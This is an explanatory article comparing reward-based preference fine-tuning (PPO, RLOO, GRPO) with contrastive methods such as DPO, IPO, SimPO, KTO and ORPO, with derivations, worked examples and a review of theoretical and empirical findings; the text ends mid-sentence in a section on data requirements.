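# Contrastive and reward-based preference fine-tuning of language models compared

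## The two ways of training on preferences

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. People or other language models judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and developers use these judgments to adjust the model's parameters so that it produces more responses like the preferred ones. Most chat models go through this stage, and developers also use it to improve summaries, code and mathematical reasoning.

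Methods for training on preferences fall into two families, reward-based and contrastive. A reward-based method first trains a separate model, the reward model, to score responses in agreement with the judgments, and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. This is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A contrastive method trains the language model directly, without a reward model, to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The most widely used is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed as a simpler way to solve the same problem.

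Researchers have disagreed since then about which works better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, pointed out that the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO, even though ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with reward-based methods. The two methods are hard to compare partly because they differ in several respects at once, although they start from the same kind of data and the same mathematical objective.

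### Imitation, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Both methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments the model writes one after another). Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution the policy. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on the examples.

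Imitation requires good examples, but Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Preference methods therefore train on pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the textbook pipeline, the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers pick one. In practice, the pairs come from more varied sources. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists pairs that human annotators marked, pairs that other language models wrote and judged, and pairs that dataset builders derived from vote counts on web forums.

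To turn choices into something a model can learn, both routes usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(z),\qquad z=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The derivation of DPO relies heavily on this fact. The model also assumes that one number per response can account for all the choices, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

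### The reward-based route

The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its training maximises the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the labellers' actual choices, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. This is ordinary classification, with no reinforcement learning in it yet. The second stage trains the policy to maximise

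$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy drifts towards text on which the reward model's scores mean little, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model becomes less coherent. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

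A programmer cannot simply differentiate this objective, because the score depends on discrete text that the policy samples. Training therefore runs as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. They need no labelled responses.
2. Let the current policy write one or more responses to each.
3. Score each finished response with the reward model, and subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the distance from the reference.
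4. Compare each result with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would earn on that prompt anyway. The difference is the advantage.
5. Raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage, lower it for the others, and start again with the changed policy.

The simplest form of step 5 is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that follows the gradient $\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$, where $R$ is the penalised reward and $b$ is the baseline. Subtracting $b$ makes the gradient estimate much less noisy and leaves its expected value unchanged, provided $b$ does not depend on the response $y$. PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they compute the baseline.

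PPO learns it. A value model, or critic, usually about as large as the policy, trains alongside and predicts the reward still to come after each token. PPO treats every token as a separate action, although the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response. It also limits the size of each update by maximising, for each token $t$ with advantage $A_t$,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

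where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a good token whose probability has already risen by 20% gets no further push. How much of this machinery language models need is doubtful. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and that PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model earned the most reward when its advantage estimate leaned least on the critic's intermediate predictions. They attribute both results to the starting point: a pre-trained and fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so wild updates are rare.

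REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) drops the critic and the token-by-token view. The policy writes $k$ responses to the same prompt, each response counts as a single action, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other $k-1$:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, also replaces the critic with a group of responses, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. RLOO gives the best one an advantage of $1.0-0.33=0.67$, while GRPO gives it $(1.0-0.5)/0.32$, about 1.5. Because of the division, a group of nearly equal responses can produce updates as large as a group with one clearly better response. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the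 KL penalty from the reward to the loss. The original experiments used 64 responses per question. Large groups are common with this method because, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

GRPO can use a trained reward model or a verifiable reward, such as a check against a known answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that needs no estimated reward model, which fits much work on reasoning, where the reward is verifiable. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses a rule-based checker and also omits the KL term. The original version trained a reward model and, in one variant, kept retraining it on the policy's newest outputs, because an old reward model may no longer suit a policy that has changed.

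### Deriving DPO from the same objective

DPO begins with the KL-penalised objective and asks what its exact solution looks like. Fix a prompt and let $r$ be any reward function. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

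$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the expression above leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

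As a recipe this is useless, since $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could ever write. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and disappears. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy and the reference model alone. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, maximise the probability of the labellers' choices, and the DPO loss follows:

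$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss is $\mathcal{L}_R$ with the reward model replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function is equivalent to one of this form, differing from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The two methods therefore have the same target policy, but they may produce different policies when data is limited or the models are imperfect.

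Suppose the policy gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, while the reference model gives them −42 and −44. Relative to the reference, the policy has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 1. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The implied probability of the human choice is $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.57$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)\approx0.55$, down from 0.69, the loss for every pair when the policy and reference are equal.

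A gradient step on the loss raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, with both terms weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. Here the weight is $0.1\times0.43$, about 0.043. If the step moves the log-probabilities to −39.5 and −45.5, the margin becomes 0.4, the loss 0.51 and the next weight 0.040. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly count for more than pairs it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

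The smaller β is, the more the two log-ratios must differ to reach a given implied probability. For 90%, they must differ by about 22 at β = 0.1, but only by about 4.4 at β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. Because the loss depends only on this difference, log-probabilities of −43 and −48 would give the same 0.55 as in the example, although both responses would then be less likely than under the reference model.

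### IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO

Many related methods soon followed DPO, including Contrastive Preference Learning, which applies a similar idea to sequential decisions such as robot control. For language models, four variants often appear in comparisons.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes the shape of the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a pair with a clear winner can push the policy ever further from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this weak regularisation as one motive for IPO. The other is a doubt about the target: the policy that is best for a Bradley-Terry reward may not be a sensible one for the actual preference probabilities. IPO instead maximises the probability of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. The result is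 a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

In the example, the log-ratios differ by 3. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so the loss is $(3-5)^2=4$. The loss falls to zero when the difference reaches 5 and rises again beyond that. Every pair gets the same target, no matter how strong the preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO therefore trains aggressively on nearly tied pairs and conservatively on pairs with an obvious winner.

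SimPO removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that DPO trains one quantity, the ratio to the reference, while the policy generates text according to another, roughly the average log-probability per token. They observed that after DPO training only about half of the training pairs had the chosen response ahead on that average. Their loss uses the average itself and adds a margin $\gamma$ that the chosen response must clear:

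$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens. Longer responses have lower total log-probability, and without dividing by length, the training favoured long, poor text. If both responses in the example have 20 tokens, their averages are −2.0 and −2.25. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69, so SimPO treats the pair as undecided, while DPO treats it as partly learned. SimPO's β works best between 2.0 and 2.5 and is not comparable with DPO's. The loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep it there.

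KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. Their method needs no pairs, only single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and such marks are cheaper and more plentiful. In the form that *MR-Align* (2025) uses, the loss for one response is $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, with

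$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

KTO uses the same implicit reward as DPO. The reference point $z_0$ is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so the loss compares each response with the policy's average output rather than with another specific response. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, and a developer can set the two to correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples.

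ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) folds preference training into SFT. It has no reference model either:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the length-normalised probability, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. The leading term is imitation of the chosen response. The other term compares odds, and *ORPO* (2024) justifies odds over plain probabilities by their mildness: a model that has not yet adapted to the task would otherwise suppress the rejected response too harshly. On the example pair, again with 20 tokens each, the imitation term is 2.0 and the odds term 0.56 before its weight λ. As *RainbowPO* (2024) observes, the imitation term also acts as a regulariser.

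### What "DPO versus PPO" compares

An experiment that compares DPO with PPO changes the loss, the source of the responses, and whether there is a separate reward model. DPO uses a classification loss on pairs of responses, while PPO uses a policy gradient. Basic DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses, which an entirely different model may have written. PPO is online, so at every step it trains on responses the current policy has just produced. Its reward model can score responses that no labeller ever saw, so PPO can also learn from prompts without labels, as Xu and colleagues stress. Even when Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same preference data, PPO still had the policy's own fresh responses to learn from.

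These features do not always occur together. Iterative DPO keeps the contrastive loss, but in each round the latest policy writes new responses, a reward model or a language-model judge labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a PPO-style loss on a fixed dataset without a reward model or fresh samples, using a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. Some experiments reported simply as DPO also use a model's own samples and a learned scorer. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues discarded the original responses, had the starting model write five new ones per prompt, and trained the DPO baseline on pairs of the best and worst responses, as picked by an existing ranking model. So when plain DPO and plain PPO perform differently, the result alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

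The methods also differ in how much memory and compute they need. PPO keeps up to four models in memory, trains two of them (the policy and the critic), and has to sample responses during training, which is slow. DPO trains only the policy and uses a fixed set of responses, so a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance and then unload it. The table leaves out the learning rate and batch size, which every method needs, and the one-off compute for training a reward model.

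| Method | Models in memory | Fresh samples | Labels | Unlabelled prompts | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | At every step | Pairs, for the reward model | Usable | β, clipping range, advantage estimation, critic training |
| RLOO | Policy, reference, reward model | At every step, at least two per prompt | Pairs, for the reward model | Usable | β, samples per prompt |
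| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model or automatic check | At every step, often a large group per prompt | Pairs for a reward model, or known answers for a check | Usable with a reward model | β, group size, clipping range |
| Iterative DPO | Policy and reference; reward model or judge between rounds | Once per round | Supplied by the reward model or judge | Usable | β, number of rounds, rule for choosing pairs |
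| DPO, IPO | Policy, reference | None | Pairs | Not usable | β (τ in IPO) |
| KTO | Policy, reference | None | Good or bad marks on single responses | Not usable | β, two weights |
| SimPO | Policy | None | Pairs | Not usable | β, γ |
| ORPO | Policy | None | Pairs | Not usable | λ |

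## What theory predicts

DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have the same target policy, so any difference in their results must come from how each falls short of that target. Theorists have mainly studied gaps in the preference data, models too limited to represent the target, and the number of preference pairs each method needs.

### When both methods reach the same policy

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent, and $\Pi$ the set of policies that the language model can represent. Each policy in $\Pi$ has an implicit reward, and these rewards form a second set, $\mathcal F_\Pi$. If $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal F_\Pi$ match up to terms that depend only on the prompt, then fitting the reward model and minimising the DPO loss are the same classification problem, and the fitted reward is $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.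 The optimal policy for this reward is $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy as DPO but takes much more computation.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. It requires that the function classes match, that both optimisations are exact and, when there is a reference model, that the language model can represent the best policy. The result holds whatever the amount or coverage of the data, and even if people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model supposes, since both methods would then be wrong in the same way.

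Finding the true optimum $\pi^*$ requires further assumptions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) proves that both methods find it if $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward $r^*$, $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$, and there are unlimited preference pairs whose responses come from the reference model. When data is scarcer, many policies may fit it equally well. The equivalence theorem then guarantees only that both methods have the same set of solutions, and they may reach different ones.

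### Responses missing from the data

Xu and colleagues argue that missing data hurts DPO more. Their example has no prompt and three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data consists of one pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

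The loss falls to zero when $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$, and does not include the probability of $y_3$. A policy that gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore fits the data perfectly, although no labeller judged $y_3$. PPO's optimal policy cannot reach this policy because it only reweights the reference probabilities, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. PPO instead puts all its probability on $y_1$.

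Xu and colleagues state a general theorem that the policies PPO can produce from a dataset are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. They are a subset because, by the derivation of DPO, every reward model that fits the data best corresponds to a policy that minimises the DPO loss. The claim that the subset is proper, meaning that DPO has extra solutions, depends entirely on the example, which in turn depends on the zero.

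If the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the DPO loss is the same as before and still permits the policy with 0.9 on $y_3$, but now the reward-based route permits it too. The single pair constrains only the gap between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the reward model can give $y_3$ any score. If it scores $y_3$ higher than $y_1$ by 0.61, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives $y_3$ nine times the probability of $y_1$, as in the bad DPO solution. A gap of 0.61 is not extreme, since it means a predicted 65% chance that $y_3$ would beat $y_1$. Even if the reference probability of $y_3$ were one in a million, a gap of about 1.5 would be enough.

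In general, DPO and reward-based fine-tuning have the same set of solutions if the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model can represent any function. Under these conditions, the implicit reward of any DPO solution is a reward model that fits the data equally well, and the DPO solution is its optimal policy. A language model's softmax output never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the strict version of the theorem does not apply to real models.

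Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a learned reward model may overrate responses unlike those in its data. They defend PPO on the grounds that it generates such responses during training and incurs a KL penalty on them. They tested this with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probability low. This supports a weaker but more useful claim than the theorem, namely that the two methods can pick different solutions from among those the data allows.

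The example also does not determine which solution DPO would find. If each response had its own free parameter, gradient descent on the single pair would raise the parameter of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. The policy would move towards $y_1$, so training from the reference model would not reach the bad solution, even though it is possible in the example. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so training on one pair changes the probabilities of other responses, and this result no longer rules out the bad solution. Whether DPO drifts towards unseen responses in practice is an empirical question, which Xu and colleagues also studied with full-sized language models.

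Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a more general account in terms of coverage. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every response and every policy in }\Pi$$

where the reference model stands for the source of the data. Partial coverage requires something similar only for the optimal policy. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, restate the theorem, offline contrastive methods need global coverage to be sure of reaching the optimal policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

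Global coverage is unrealistic for a language model. If $\Pi$ includes a policy that always gives one particular long answer, $C$ must be at least one divided by the reference probability of that answer, which is an extremely large number. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee for DPO in nearly every real case, but it does not show that DPO fails in those cases. The theorem's counterexample is an implicit reward that is close to the true one but whose policy is far from the reference model. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) find it unclear whether DPO would ever output this counterexample.

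Regularisation explains better than exploration why online training needs less coverage. Swamy and colleagues explain that offline methods cannot regularise properly towards the reference model because their loss depends only on responses in the dataset, while an online method measures the KL divergence on responses sampled from the current policy. Raheja and Pochhi instead attribute the result to exploration, since a method that generates its own responses can find good ones that the data lacks. Exploration cannot fully explain the result, because the reward model has no labels for those responses either and can only extrapolate. The remedy of Song and colleagues, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), fits the regularisation explanation. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, without a reward model.

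### Models too limited to fit the target

The discussion so far has assumed that the models can represent whatever they need to. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true function. Shi and colleagues show with small examples that the better method depends on which model is misspecified.

In a simple example, three responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $u$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{u}$, $e^{-u}$ and 1, so it cannot raise the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ together. Under DPO, pairs in which $y_1$ beats $y_3$ push $u$ up and pairs in which $y_2$ beats $y_3$ push it down equally hard, so the policy stays at the reference model, with an average reward of 0.67. A reward-based method that uses the true reward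 can put nearly all the probability on $y_1$. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy's average reward is about 0.89 even after subtracting the KL penalty.

Reversing the limitation leaves the policy unrestricted but allows the reward model to produce only scores of the form $v$, $-v$ and 0, plus a constant. The same cancellation now happens in the reward model, so it scores all three responses equally. With no reward differences to optimise, reinforcement learning returns the reference model, with a value of 0.67. DPO finds the optimal policy, with a value of 0.96.

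With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the results of Shi and colleagues are as follows:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| **Policy class does not** | The reward-based method is at least as good, sometimes strictly better | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either may win |

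Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh responses from the current policy, changes this table less than one might hope. In the lower left case, Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO. But when both classes are misspecified and match each other, it can beat both offline DPO and the reward-based method, because a limited model cannot be accurate everywhere and fresh samples shift its accuracy towards the responses the policy gives.

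They tested these predictions by comparing online DPO with the reward-based method on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a second GPT-2 model as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. The reward-based method did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was limited or when both were. They attributed the last result to an especially weak reward model.

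These tests confirm the mechanism when an experimenter deliberately creates the limitation. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier large experiments as support, but this evidence is weaker. For example, they find that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, and they attribute this to the paper's weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for three epochs. They may well be right, but without a separate measure of how badly each model fits, the theory can accommodate any result by attributing a DPO win to a poor reward model and a PPO win to a limited policy.

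Gopalan and colleagues point out that the example in which DPO leaves the policy unchanged also depends on a convenient symmetry. In their own, more worrying example, DPO makes the policy worse than it was at the start. They use the same one-parameter policy and uniform reference model, with true rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, so the average reward starts at 1. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare $y_1$ with $y_3$. DPO then sets $u$ so that the implicit rewards of these two differ by the correct amount, 1, which at β = 1 means $u=1$. That raises the probability of $y_1$ from 33% to 67%, but it lowers that of $y_2$, the best response, to 9%, and the average reward falls to 0.85. If nearly all the pairs compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ instead, $u$ becomes −0.5 and the average reward rises to 1.20.

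This example has unlimited labels, which are as accurate as Bradley-Terry allows. The reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with $C=3$. Whether DPO succeeds or fails depends only on the mix of comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues show that this follows from a general property of DPO. It chooses the implicit reward in $\mathcal F_\Pi$ whose predicted choices come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares it. These weights are harmless if the true reward lies in $\mathcal F_\Pi$, but otherwise they determine which errors DPO makes. A reward-based method with an accurate reward would never do worse than the reference model here, since it could always leave that model unchanged. This advantage depends on the reward model being less limited than the policy, because a reward model with the same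 single parameter would fail in the same way.

Their correction, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an extra number $\delta$, which training adjusts along with the policy:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n}\delta_j\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x_j)\Big\|^2$$

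The extra numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so it no longer distorts the policy's parameters. Without the penalty, they could fit every label on their own and leave the policy with nothing to learn. The penalty restricts them to combinations that would not have changed the policy in reinforcement learning. In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the extra numbers absorb. The result is $u=-0.5/\beta$, a step in the right direction regardless of which responses the dataset compares most often.

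Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the reward-based solution when β is large enough to keep the policy very near the reference model. In practice, β is usually much smaller, around 0.1. Their experiments are still encouraging. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 33% after the best other contrastive method and 39% after AuxDPO. But they did not test a reward-based method, so the results don't establish that AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help by compensating for labelling errors, which would have little to do with misspecification.

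### Why a reward model could help at all

Neither method is consistently better under misspecification. Yet Swamy and colleagues found that online training beat offline DPO even when the reward model and the policy had the same architecture, starting point and data, conditions close to those of their own equivalence theorem. This result is odd in information-theoretic terms, because a reward model can contain no more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none.

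After considering five other explanations, Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward is often simpler than the policy it leads to. In many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, which they call the generation-verification gap. For example, a reader can tell whether a summary is accurate without being able to write a good one.

For language models the difference has a precise form. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it must know how promising each unfinished response is. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$, where

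$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose a good response has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0, with β = 1. The reference model produces a good response half the time after the opening token A, but only one time in ten after B, so $q^*$ is 0.62 for A and 0.16 for B. A reward model only has to distinguish good complete responses from bad ones. DPO also has to fit these intermediate values from labels on whole responses, and the values depend on the reference model.

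Reinforcement learning must eventually compute the same values, but it can compute them from the reward model instead of extracting them from preference data. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model in effect narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all of $\Pi$.

The paper acknowledges a gap in this argument. If $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal F_\Pi$ match, both methods choose from equally many functions, and the reward model has no advantage under the usual counting arguments. The paper therefore also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when the network could represent both. Much evidence from deep learning supports this assumption, but nobody has a way to measure how simple the reward for good summaries is.

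Indirect evidence comes from summarisation experiments with Pythia models. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several sampled summaries about as well as reward models of equal size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. Reward models that scored whole responses also predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs.

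Two experiments tested whether online training loses its advantage over offline DPO when the policy should be about as easy to learn as the reward. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, for which planning ahead hardly matters. Online training improved the win rate over offline DPO by only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A verifier for this reward must encode the human summary, and a model that encodes it can output it directly, so judging is as hard as writing. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

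Both outcomes match the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result has another plausible explanation. A model has no access to the human summary for a prompt it has never seen, so the learned reward model may have been too poor to help. The two-word test is more persuasive, though a two-word summary may also leave little room for any method to improve.

### How much data each method needs

If rewards are simpler than policies, a reward-based method should need fewer preference pairs. The proven results are less tidy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds for rewards that are linear in $d$ features and policies of the corresponding form. In the summary that Shi and colleagues give, the statistical error with $n$ pairs is of order

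$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\ \text{ for the reward-based method},\qquad \frac{d}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

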